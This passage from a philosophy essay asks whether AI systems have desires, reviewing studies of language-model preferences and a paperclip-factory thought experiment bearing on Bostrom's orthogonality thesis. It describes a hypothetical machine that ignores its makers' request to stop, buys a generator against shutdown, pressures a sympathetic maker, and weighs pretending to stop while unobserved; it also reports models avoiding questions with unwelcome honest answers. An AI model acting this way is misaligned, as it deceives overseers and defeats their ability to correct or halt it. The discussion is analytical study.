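The figure of ten to one comes from curves that they fitted to many answers. They assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* × ln *N* + *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* and *b* may differ between countries. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, because ln 1 is 0, and saving ten American lives has about the same utility, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Such a curve is also odd because saving 100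 people instead of 10 adds no more utility than saving 10 instead of one.

### Wants, mistakes and the letter A

If a person gave these answers, we would look for another explanation, such as a misunderstanding of the question, before concluding that she thought Americans were worth a tenth as much as Japanese people. Mazeika and colleagues told the models that each option was an observation about the world, and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. A model might take the news that people in Pakistan had survived to imply that medicine was reaching the poor. Ascribing this extra belief to the model makes its values seem less bizarre, but it explains the answers about Japan less well, because Japan is rich.

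The choices may also depend partly on something irrelevant to the outcomes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tried to measure the size of this effect. They offered twelve models choices between investments, describing each investment by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models had to answer with a single token. For seven of them, the researchers could also read the internal scores that determine how likely each token is, which showed how strongly a model favoured an option without asking it repeatedly.

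The models were sensible about the investments themselves. All twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk over one that was worse in both ways. On a test of transitivity, scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for four other models. Every model was averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster represented this with the formula

utility = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

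where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one investment has a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. A small model called Qwen 3 has a β of 0.0031, which gives the safer investment a utility of 5.6 and the riskier one 8.8. Ministral 3 has a β of 0.0114, which gives them 4.4 and 0.1. So the first model should take the risk and the second should not.

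But when the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the labels. GPT-4o chose the same label more than 99 per cent of the time. Adding a third investment that was worse than both also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two.

Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of the labels by swapping them. Suppose a model scores option A 3 points above option B, then scores A 1 point below B after the two investments trade labels. Half the difference between 3 and −1 is 2, so the model favours the investment originally labelled A by 2 points and the label A itself by 1.

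This calculation treats an investment called A and the same investment called B as a single outcome. John Broome's example of the traveller Maurice showed that we can't always take this for granted. If we counted them as two outcomes, the model could be perfectly coherent and have a slight desire to print the letter A. Nobody takes this seriously, and Buchanan and Foster give a reason not to. They found that the label makes a visible difference only when the investments are about equally good, so the desire would have to be very weak. But an interpreter who dismisses it as a bias is also relying on a view about what is worth wanting, or at least about which differences an agent is likely to care about.

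Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions with the options in both orders, so a bias towards one label can't explain why GPT-4o ranked Japanese lives above American ones. The ranking seems to concern the outcomes themselves, though it could still appear only when someone asks for it.

### Offering a model what it prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether language models will go to some trouble to get what they want, as people usually do. The researchers first had seven models rank outcomes in four domains. Three domains involved numbers of lives saved, among followers of different religions, people of different nationalities or animals of different species, and the fourth involved political policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had set aside with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent, and at least 88.9 per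 cent in each of the 28 combinations of model and domain.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told each model that its work was an entry in a competition, and that if it won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. In one version the model had ranked this outcome highly, and in the other it had ranked it near the bottom. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had offered, judged which piece of work was better.

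Across 8,400 such pairs, leaving out ties, the judges chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger utility gap between the two outcomes made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

The models could have done better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a passage urging the model to make an effort, the judges chose its work 76.8 per cent of the time. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" essayist or translator, rather than a "skilled" one, raised its success rate to 61.2 per cent. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the model's work beat work done for no stated cause only 40.5 per cent of the time.

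Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not reveal desires that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. An interpreter could reply that the models want the outcomes but don't believe, rightly, that the sponsor exists. But then it is puzzling that the models did worse work when the sponsor offered to fund something harmful. Perhaps training has made them reluctant to be involved in harm, whether or not they think it is real.

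Someone can also prefer an outcome without working harder for it. A conscientious translator may like one charity more than another and still translate equally well for both. But if she thought that a thousand lives depended on one of the translations, and she could do better, we would expect her to work harder on that one.

A simpler interpretation is that the models want to do what they are asked in the prompt, about as well as they are asked to do it. This explains why they respond to encouragement and to flattering descriptions of their skill, and why a prize makes no difference. It also explains the rankings, because a model that wants to do as it is told will choose between two outcomes when someone tells it to. On this interpretation, GPT-4o's answers about Japanese and American lives show how it answers that sort of question, and we don't have to say that it wants Japanese people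 to live at the expense of Americans.

Charity favours this interpretation, since being helpful is a more reasonable aim than valuing people by nationality. It also fits the competition results better, at least for the seven models in the experiment, so charity doesn't have to outweigh the evidence about behaviour in this case. Those seven did not include GPT-4o or the most advanced models of the time, and Zhou and Ackerman allow that other models, or the same ones in other settings, might act on their rankings.

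### Choosing work and then doing it

A model that ranks imaginary outcomes doesn't face the consequences of its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. In one experiment, a model chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.

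Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. The difference was larger in more capable models. A wish to save effort would not explain the difference, because creative answers of the same length take as many tokens to write.

In another experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but Wang and colleagues wrote 20 of them by letting the models write whatever they liked and then devising questions that would call for similar writing. The models had mostly written contemplative essays about subjects like memory, attention and silence. (Another language model classified 336 out of 400 essays as contemplative in tone.) Nearly every model preferred these 20 questions to all the ordinary kinds. Wang and colleagues call this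 a preference for leisure.

The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measured the strength of preferences in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's score by 310 points, so a model would choose a similar question without one about six times out of seven. In a third experiment, with realistic professional tasks, models tended to choose scientific and technical work and avoid real estate. The researchers cut these answers off after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the models beforehand.

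Economists call choices like these revealed preferences, because people have a reason to choose truthfully when they will get what they choose. But they have this reason only if they care what they get. If a model doesn't care whether it converts 20 temperatures or 40, having to do the work gives it no incentive to choose truthfully. For an interpretationist, though, the choices are evidence of desires even if we don't assume that the models care what they get. The models are disposed to do one thing rather than another across many different tasks, and desires help to explain patterns of this sort.

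None of these wants is bizarre by human standards, since most people dislike tedious work and would rather not give bad news. An interpreter can therefore ascribe them easily, perhaps too easily. A model might avoid boring jobs only because it is imitating how people talk about them in the writing it learned from. When an agent seems to want what we would want in its place, that is usually a reason to think we have understood it, but it is a weaker reason when the agent has learned from millions of descriptions of what people want.

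Richard Grandy's principle of humanity leads to a different conclusion, because a language model's history is not much like ours. A new conversation can start without any memory of the last one, so the model can't be tired from earlier tedious work. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, and conclude that developers did not train the aversion to tedium on purpose. But they could not test the models before the later stages of training, so they don't know whether the aversion came from the human writing the models learned from. Until someone finds out, we can say that the models avoid tedium, but we can't be sure that they mind it.

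### One agent or many

So far we have assumed that a language model is a single agent with a single set of wants. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection to ascribing beliefs and desires to a model may be that its behaviour is unstable. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make the model behave very differently, so it is hard to see it as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies.

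One view is that each conversation produces a new agent. If you ask a model for poems on Monday and play chess against it on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. This agent is very like Dennett's chess program, except that it lasts only as long as the conversation.

If this is right, it is unclear whose preferences the experiments measured. Mazeika and colleagues combined answers from many separate queries, so the utility function they fitted would describe a crowd of short-lived agents. A crowd can have circular preferences even when each member is consistent. Yet the largest models had hardly any circular preferences, so these agents must agree about most things. The obvious explanation is that they all inherit something from the same trained network, in which case the preferences might belong to the network after all.

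The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Its inconsistent statements would then be evidence that it lies, rather than that it has no beliefs. This is close to the interpretation that best fitted the competition results. But a goal as flexible as pleasing the user could explain nearly any answer after the event. The interpretation is useful only if we can use it to predict what the model will do, for example that it will give opposite opinions to two users who have made their own opinions clear.

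Goldstein and Levinstein see better evidence of desires in agents that write software. These systems divide a large job into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that the fault is in a certain file. The case is complicated, they say, because the agent gets its goal from the user's instructions and usually begins each session with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models shallow tendencies and no settled way of deciding between them. They conclude that the question is still open.

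The first complication doesn't seem very serious. An accountant may want a set of figures to add up only because her employer asked her to check them, but she still wants them to. The complication does suggest that the agent's goal is not final. It wants the code to work because the user does, and it would drop the goal if the user changed his mind.

Lederman and Mahowald are more willing to ascribe attitudes to language models, but only if interpretationism is true. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is likely to be true of her, and it answers that she reads French and holds office hours. In principle we could explain this answer by tracing the calculations inside the network, but it is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do. Lederman and Mahowald compare the model's mistakes to slips of the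 tongue. We explain a slip by biology instead of by what the speaker wanted, and we don't conclude that she wants nothing. If a model contradicted itself about everything, however, an interpretationist should deny that it had any beliefs.

The main alternative Lederman and Mahowald consider comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A photocopier can produce a meaningful sentence about Shakespeare without wanting to tell us anything, because a person wrote the original. They argue that this view can account for most of what language models write, even when the sentences are new, but that it has more difficulty explaining new names. If a model makes up the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, the name seems to refer to him, but nobody in the training data used it that way. On a standard theory, whoever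 introduces a name has to intend it to refer to someone. So either the model has intentions or we need a different theory of names.

This is an argument that language models have some attitudes, but it is little evidence about which ones they have. A model could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre without having any final goals, and certainly without valuing people by nationality.

### Reading goals from the inside

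Chalmers proposes using internal facts as well as behaviour, as Lewis's interpreter did with Karl. He would like researchers to build what he calls a thought logger, which would take the computations inside an AI system and list its attitudes as they changed. An entry might record that the system had the goal of winning a chess game and gave a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moved its queen to a certain square.

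The logger would need to record more than which concepts were active. If a system was representing killing and humans, we would need to know whether it was representing that someone should kill humans or that no one should, and whether it wanted this, believed it or was only supposing it for the sake of argument.

Current methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. One method uses a probe, a small program that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to classify which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the network's activity so that the probes classified a black piece as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The researchers could train these probes because they knew where the pieces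 were. To train a probe for goals, we would already need to know the system's goals, so it is not obvious how to do it.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict utilities from the internal activity of their models. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. But the probes were trained on the models' own choices, so they could only show that the activity carries information about what a model will choose. The activity might be a desire for the outcome or a judgement about which answer the prompt calls for. We could learn more by strengthening it and seeing what else changes. If a model then wrote better essays to save Japanese lives, as well as choosing those lives more often when asked, the activity would more plausibly be a desire.

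Researchers could also avoid the problem by giving a model a preference themselves. Buchanan and Foster further trained a version of Llama to choose investments as someone with a particular attitude to risk would. They aimed for a β of 0.0001, which is almost indifference to risk, in one case and 0.0045 in another. On choices that had not appeared in the training, they estimated the models' β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. The training also nearly eliminated the bias towards one label.

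This method does not require the preference to be sensible. The same procedure could presumably train a model to favour investments whose expected return is an odd number. The model's choices would fit a utility function, and we would know that the training had produced it.

Chalmers would probably let us say that such a model had a goal, in a broad sense. He suggests that we can avoid much of the argument about whether AI systems have minds by speaking of generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has the goal of keeping the room at 70 degrees, whether or not it wants anything. But he also thinks that any system with goals should at least tend to do what it represents as a way of achieving them. A model might choose odd-numbered returns when offered two investments, but do nothing to find such investments when it had the chance. We would then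 have little reason to say that odd numbers were its goal. It would be much harder to deny that they were if the model searched the markets for such investments and turned down better offers.

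## Whether a machine that makes paperclips wants them

A model that sought odd-numbered returns in the markets would have a strange goal, but only within one narrow job. Suppose a company puts a machine in charge of a whole factory, with its own bank account and a fleet of lorries. The machine gets good prices from steel merchants, repairs its own furnaces and forecasts the cost of scrap better than anyone in the trade. It also uses everything it controls to make paperclips. When the wire runs low, it melts down the warehouse shelving, and then any lorries it can spare.

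At least four interpretations would explain why the machine makes paperclips. It may want paperclips for their own sake. It may want money and expect to sell the paperclips at a profit. It may want its makers' approval and think that they want paperclips. Or it may want nothing and just run a routine that turns metal into paperclips.

### Three tests

On an ordinary working day the machine would make paperclips on any of these interpretations, so we need to consider some unusual days.

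Suppose a buyer offers the machine a million pounds for a tonne of its wire, which it can spend on anything except what would help it make more paperclips. A paperclip weighs about a gram, so the wire would make a million of them, and they would sell for perhaps £5,000. If the machine's utility is the number of paperclips, keeping the wire is worth 1,000,000 and selling it is worth nothing. If its utility is its wealth in pounds, keeping the wire is worth 5,000 and selling it is worth 1,000,000.

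On another day, its makers ask it to stop. They explain that they have enough paperclips for forty years and want to keep their remaining lorries.

Later the steel merchants refuse to deal with the machine, and the only metal it has left is a 100-kilogram crate of stainless-steel cutlery. The cutlery would sell for £3,000, but the 100,000 paperclips the machine could make from it would sell for only £500. Nobody has ever made paperclips from cutlery in this factory, and the machine would have to redesign a furnace to do it.

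| Interpretation | Offer of money that buys no wire | Plea from its makers to stop | Only cutlery left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips for their own sake | Refuses | Carries on | Redesigns the furnace and melts the cutlery |
| Wants money | Accepts | Carries on only while paperclips make a profit | Sells the cutlery |
| Wants approval, and thinks its makers want paperclips | Refuses, unless its makers would prefer the money | Stops | Melts the cutlery, if nobody has asked it to stop |
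| Wants nothing | Ignores the offer | Carries on | Stands idle |

No single test shows whether a machine wants paperclips. A machine that ignores its makers' plea to stop may want them, or it may understand the plea no better than a mill would. Melting down cutlery for more paperclips shows that the machine is not like a mill, but a machine that wanted its makers' approval would do the same.

A machine that wanted paperclips might also respond to the plea by pretending to stop. Suppose it could make another 10 million paperclips, but thinks that if it carries on openly there is an even chance that its makers will switch it off before it makes any. Carrying on would then yield 5 million paperclips on average. If standing idle for a month removed the risk and meant making 1 million fewer paperclips, pretending would yield 9 million. To tell whether it was pretending, we would have to see what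 it did when it thought its makers weren't watching.

### Rescuing the other interpretations

Suppose the machine refuses the money, carries on after the plea and melts the cutlery. Someone who thinks it wants money could reply that it thought the buyer was a swindler. Someone who thinks it wants approval could say that it thought the letters were forged, or that the visit was a test of its loyalty. We can check some of these replies by having the buyer pay in advance and the makers start dismantling the factory.

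But Lewis's exchange of equivalent worlds shows that we could never rule out all such replies. We can always say that the machine wants its makers to be pleased and is certain that they secretly are, whatever they do. So we can establish at most that the paperclip interpretation is the only one that fits without giving the machine beliefs for which it has no evidence.

The machine's ability makes it especially hard to accept that it holds those beliefs. When its makers plan to cut off the electricity, it buys a generator the day before. It works out which of them is most likely to relent, and telephones her. If it wants their approval, it must fail to recognise that they are angry, even though it uses an accurate picture of their anger for every other purpose. A much stupider machine, which couldn't read letters or recognise a protest, could more easily be wrong about what its makers wanted.

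We can also keep the view that the machine wants nothing by adding instructions to its routine, such as how to redesign furnaces, buy generators and phone the most sympathetic maker. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which acts the same whatever the rewards are, would fit everything the machine could ever do. But if we find out what is in the routine only by watching the machine, we can't use the routine to predict what the machine will do next, as we can with the paperclip interpretation.

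A better reason to say that the machine wants nothing is that it may not feel anything. Smithies and Weiss thought that wanting something for its own sake requires a disposition to feel attracted to it. If they are right and the machine feels nothing, it has no final goals at all, so the doubt applies to money or happiness as much as to paperclips.

### What each account would conclude

The main interpretationists did not develop their theories with this machine in mind, so we have to infer what each would say about it.

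On Lewis's account, fit comes first, and the two remaining interpretations fit equally well. The first gives the machine a strange want, for paperclips, and sensible beliefs. The second gives it a sensible want and a secret conviction, which no evidence could change, that everyone is delighted. Lewis's principles of humanity count against both, since they cover what an agent finds plausible as well as what it wants. He didn't say how to weigh a strange want against a strange belief. But Elliott points out that Lewis warned against making people out to be too rational, and the second interpretation doesn't make the machine very rational anyway. The first interpretation seems better.

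Lewis also requires the machine's inner state to come close enough to playing the usual role of a desire. The state makes the machine buy wire when wire is cheap, refuse bad bargains and change its plans when they fail, and it differs from an ordinary desire only in having an unusual sort of object. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis allowed that there might soon be artificial intelligences in which states quite unlike human brain states play these roles.

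Davidson's view is harder to apply, because he never said how much agreement is enough. The machine agrees with us about the melting point of steel and the opening hours of the bank. Like us, it wants the furnace not to explode, the roads to stay open and its suppliers to keep their promises, but only for the sake of paperclips. If only final goals count as shared values, it shares none of ours, and Davidson might have to deny that it has thoughts. It would then have no beliefs about steel either, and its success in bargaining would be hard to explain.

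Davidson's method of interpretation suggests a more generous answer, because it depends only on how welcome a piece of news would be, not on whether the speaker wants the thing for itself or as a means. The machine and a merchant would both be unhappy that the roof is leaking, and they would agree about a great many other sentences. An interpreter could match most of the machine's preferences to his own before noticing that it was also glad to hear that a hospital was selling its beds for scrap. On this reading of Davidson, they share enough preferences for the interpreter to conclude that the machine wants paperclips.

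Williams, who holds that the correct interpretation makes an agent as reasonable as possible, would be more reluctant to accept the paperclip interpretation, because there is no obvious reason to want paperclips for their own sake. But the approval interpretation also makes the machine unreasonable. The case is similar to that of the man counting sand in the Sahara, whose worthless goal we accepted because the alternatives gave him too many bad beliefs.

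But it isn't clear how to count these failings. Suppose the makers have sent a thousand letters asking the machine to stop. On the approval interpretation, it has misread the evidence a thousand times, while on the paperclip interpretation we could say either that it has one worthless goal or that it has also ignored a good reason to stop a thousand times. Williams gives no rule for choosing between these counts. If we count every ignored reason, the two interpretations may be about equally bad, and there may be no fact about which is right. On the approval interpretation, though, we would still have to explain how the machine uses its makers' anger to plan ahead without believing that they are angry, so I think the paperclip interpretation is better.

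For Dennett, successful prediction settles the question. The paperclip interpretation predicted all three results and will probably predict the next one, so on his view the machine wants paperclips. If the company built the machine to make as many paperclips as it could, that was the obvious want for Dennett's interpreter to ascribe from the start. If the company built it to make a profit, the interpreter would first assume that it wanted money, and would drop that assumption when the machine turned down a million pounds.

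Dennett's method assumes that the machine is rational, but prediction may need less rationality than he thought. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels discuss an argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor found in Dennett's work, that any behaviour is compatible with any beliefs and desires unless we assume that people are rational. They reply that we only need to know how rational someone is, and in what ways she falls short. If the machine always pays too much for wire on Fridays, an interpreter who has noticed this can predict its Friday bids without thinking it wise to overpay or to want paperclips.

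### Does its history make the want reasonable?

Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, the machine's history might support ascribing a strange want to it. Suppose engineers trained the machine in simulated factories, and after each of 10 million simulated days they strengthened whatever in its network had led to more paperclips. This training would explain a want for paperclips, but it is less clear that the principle lets us ascribe one.

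An interpreter who imagines himself in the machine's place may get the wrong answer. If his parents had praised him for every paperclip he made, he would probably have come to want their praise, and paperclips only as a way of getting it. This would lead him back to the approval interpretation, which did badly on the tests. To do better, he has to imagine not only having the machine's history but also learning as it learns. He is then relying on what he knows about training rather than the analogy with himself that Grandy recommended.

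History matters less in Lewis's version of the principle, which required Karl to share our basic values. In the model Lewis proposed in 1983, an agent's life gives it evidence but leaves its basic values fixed. Training of this sort isn't evidence, because ten million days in simulated factories changed what the machine pursues without necessarily showing it anything good about paperclips. So in this model the machine's history doesn't make its final goal more reasonable, and its behaviour alone has to overcome the presumption against ascribing that goal.

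This may be a fault in the model, since Lewis admitted that he had left out changes in basic values, and people do seem to acquire new basic values. A miser may start by wanting money for what it will buy and end by wanting it for itself, and we understand him better once we know how this change happened. An interpreter who accepts this explanation of the miser should accept a similar one for the machine. Williams could accept both explanations and still say that neither gives anyone a reason to want money or paperclips for their own sake.

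The difference matters most when there is little behaviour to go on. Suppose someone switches the machine off for good after one morning, when it has made 300 paperclips and nobody has tested it. Its engineers' records show that this kind of training usually produces machines that pursue paperclips even when no one rewards them. If history can make a final goal intelligible, we should say that the machine wanted paperclips. If we must assume that the machine shares our basic values unless its behaviour shows otherwise, we should look for a more ordinary want, such as approval. That conclusion seems wrong, given those records. But Lewis could avoid it by considering what the machine would have done if it had stayed on, since his interpreter knows the machine's dispositions as well as its past.

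A history may not be necessary. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis discusses a man who has just come into existence through a chance assembly of atoms, and whose brain states exactly match yours and typically play the same roles. Lewis insists that there must be a good sense in which this man believes what you do. By the same reasoning, if a copy of the machine came together by chance in a scrapyard, it could want paperclips. Williams might disagree, as he did about Sally's chance duplicate, because the copy's parts would have no functions. The company's machine would not have this problem, since its makers gave its parts functions.

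### The madman and the Martian

So far we have interpreted the machine by looking only at the machine. Lewis came to think this was the wrong way to interpret a human being.

Lewis's reason came from "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), where he imagined a man whose pain has very unusual causes and effects. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no inclination to get rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who behaves just as we do when hurt, but with cavities inflating in his feet instead of our brain activity. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain. But the madman seems not to be in pain if pain is whatever state plays the usual role of pain, and the Martian isn't in pain if pain is a particular state of the human brain.

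As Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, Lewis combined the two ideas. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the usual causes and effects of pain in members of that population. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his brain is in the state that makes other humans wince and groan.

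Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, applied this to beliefs and desires. He now thought that his original question about Karl had been "unduly individualistic". He drew a comparison with a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a fault in one calculator made the same state lead it to do something quite different, we would still say that it has that number in register 17, because that is what the state is for in calculators of its kind.

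Similarly, an interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for humans in general, and then use it to infer from the state of Karl's brain what he wants. Karl might want to be famous even if nothing he does would suggest it. Elliott emphasises that, for the same reason, a person with total paralysis can be in pain.

This makes it easier for a human to have a bizarre desire. Suppose people seek whatever a certain region of their brain represents, such as tea or music. In Dora's brain, that region represents paperclips, but she is paralysed and has never picked one up. An interpreter who considered only Dora would have little reason to think she wanted paperclips. But the best scheme for interpreting humans treats whatever that region represents as something the person wants, so Dora wants paperclips. The presumption against strange wants hardly matters here, because one odd desire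 among billions of ordinary ones barely worsens the scheme as a whole.

The example assumes that a person's desires are separate items that an interpreter could find one at a time. Lewis left that open, and thought beliefs might be more like a map, from which we can't tear a scrap that shows only that one suburb is east of another. If desires are like this too, an interpreter would have to compare Dora's whole system of desires with other people's.

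Interpreting a state by what it usually does in others of the same kind can also replace a bizarre desire with an ordinary one. Suppose a state that makes nearly everyone seek company makes Ned hoard paperclips instead. On this approach, Ned wants company, even though he ignores his visitors and goes on sorting paperclips. This is hard to believe, but we reason the same way about the faulty calculator.

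Lewis didn't think that any theory based on causal roles could fully respect both the intuition that a mental state can occasionally fail to play its usual role and the intuition that Karl's desires depend only on Karl. On his compromise view, other people help determine what Karl's states are, but cases like the madman's must be rare.

The paperclip machine is more like the Martian than the madman. Its materials are unlike ours and what it wants is odd, but its want leads it to plan, bargain and take precautions, as wants usually do. If a whole population of such machines made paperclips in this way, Lewis's view would give us no new reason to doubt that they wanted paperclips.

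### The only one of its kind

But suppose there is only one such machine. Lewis said that if Karl were a unique being, it would be right to ask about him alone. He even considered that human brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and some of his counterparts, versions of him that might have existed. He thought that looking at the kind would then make little difference.

We should therefore interpret a unique machine by what it does, what it would do in other circumstances, and what slightly different versions of it would do. If the cable to its motors snaps, it can still want paperclips, because it would make them if the cable were intact. But because there are no other machines of its kind, we can't explain away its strange goal by saying that the state that normally makes such machines seek approval has malfunctioned in this one.

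Smithies and colleagues think such cases show that Lewis was wrong about the mind. They start with Capgras delusion, in which someone is convinced that an impostor has replaced a person close to them, often a spouse. Some patients go on living calmly with the supposed impostor. Smithies and colleagues argue that these patients still believe what they say, because they feel convinced of it. They then imagine a patient whose conviction does not affect anything in a sensible way, including what he says, and then someone all of whose beliefs are like this. Finally, they imagine a Martian with such a mind who is the only member of his species, "a community of one". They think he could feel pain and have beliefs just as we do. Lewis can't agree, because the Martian's states are physically unlike ours and do not play the usual roles in anyone.

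Their argument is mainly about belief, but we can construct a similar case about wanting. Imagine a unique machine that feels a strong attraction to staplers. The feeling has no effect on its behaviour, and it goes on making paperclips as skilfully as before. Lewis would have to say that it wants paperclips, while someone who thinks that feeling is what matters could say that it wants staplers. This disagreement is serious, but it doesn't support the view that a paperclip machine must want something sensible, because if feelings decide the question, a machine could presumably feel attracted to paperclips too.

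It may also be unclear which population a machine belongs to. Lewis listed four considerations in favour of a population: that it is the human one, that the individual belongs to it, that he is not exceptional in it, and that it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward objects that these give no answer for a mad Martian, because three populations each meet two of the four. Humans meet the first and are a natural kind. Martians are a natural kind that he belongs to. Mad Martians are a group that he belongs to and is not exceptional in.

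Alward finds a similar problem with robots. Robots of the same design include the robot we are interpreting, and it is not exceptional among them, but they are not a natural kind. Humans again meet the other two conditions. If we chose humans as the population for our machine, we would have to conclude that it wants nothing, because it has no human brain states. That would be a bad reason to deny that it wants paperclips. In the postscript, Lewis considers only kinds to which Karl belongs, which would exclude humans here.

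The restriction still leaves a choice between broader and narrower kinds. Suppose the company builds 1,000 machines to one design. In 999 of them, a certain state makes the machine do whatever its makers seem to want, and these machines stop making paperclips when asked. The remaining machine is wired wrongly, so the same state makes it produce paperclips whatever anyone says. The faulty machine wants its makers' approval, just as Ned wants company, if its kind includes everything built to that design, but it wants paperclips if its kind includes only machines with its wiring.

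Lewis accepted that there may be no fact about which kind is right. He suggested that we could then ascribe only the attitudes on which the competing schemes agree or, more daringly, all the attitudes that any of them ascribes. We couldn't say that the faulty machine has either final goal under the first policy, but we would ascribe both under the second. So it may be easier to ascribe a bizarre goal to a machine that is unique than to one that is merely unusual.

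It is not even obvious when two machines that learn are in the same state. Exact copies of one trained network are like calculators from one production line, but two networks trained separately may store similar goals in very different ways. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis describes two calculators that differ only in the position of a switch, which sends a carried digit to register A or B. He advises us to say that the same state plays the role in both, namely a state of whichever register the switch selects. We might find a similar description that covers both networks, but one may not exist.

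Finally, suppose our machine is the only one of its kind this year, and the company builds the 999 obedient ones next year. If they belong to the same kind, what our machine wants could change from paperclips to approval, even though nothing inside it has changed and it still melts cutlery. Smithies and colleagues find this kind of dependence on other individuals bizarre. Lewis could reply that the obedient machines were always possible, and that an interpreter should have taken such possibilities into account from the start. But then the interpreter would need to know what is typical of machines that nobody has built, and Lewis did not explain how to work that out.

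## Whether any of this limits the orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about all possible machines, not only the factory machine. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. His examples of final goals were counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible. He thought an AI with a goal like these would be easier to build than one with human values.

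If charity makes bizarre goals hard to ascribe, some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. The objection that an agent could have any utility function, because any utility function is coherent, conflates three different claims.

### Consistent, maximised, wanted

We might claim that a utility function is mathematically consistent, which requires only that it give each outcome a single number. We might instead claim that some possible behaviour would maximise it, or that we would be correct to ascribe it to some agent as what that agent wants.

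A consistent utility function may be impossible to maximise. Suppose a genie asks a woman to name a whole number and promises her that many paperclips. If her utility is the number of paperclips she gets, no answer maximises it, because the next number up would always get her more.

Other utility functions are too easy to maximise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, gives the example of wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. A utility function that gives 1 to outcomes like that and 0 to all others is consistent, but it gives every possible outcome 0, so any action maximises it.

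A stone maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the stone lying where it is and 0 to it being anywhere else. Nobody concludes that the stone wants to lie there, since its weight already explains why it does. Similarly, when Petra buys her weekly lottery ticket, she maximises a utility function that rewards her for doing whatever she does, but it would be odd to say that this function describes what she wants.

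Charity limits only what we can correctly ascribe to an agent. Every utility function could therefore be consistent even if some of them described nobody's preferences. And even if nobody could want only paperclips, something might still be able to behave in the way that produces the most paperclips.

### What Bostrom allowed for

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, and Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational.

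Bostrom didn't need to disagree, because the man could still be very good at planning. He will care about the pain like anyone else when Tuesday comes, so if he is clever, he will make sure now that he can't back out. Bostrom argued similarly that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan very well but lack whatever it takes to understand them.

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom added that an agent may not have a set of motivations unless they are functionally integrated with how it makes decisions. If a file in the factory machine's memory contains the words "make staplers", but no other part of the machine ever reads the file, then the machine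 doesn't want to make staplers.

Bostrom comes closest to interpretationism in this last exception, where he accepts that having a goal may require more than storing a description of it. But this requirement is about how a goal works, and a goal of making paperclips can meet it as easily as a goal of making people happy. To use charity against him, an interpretationist would have to add a condition about what the goal is.

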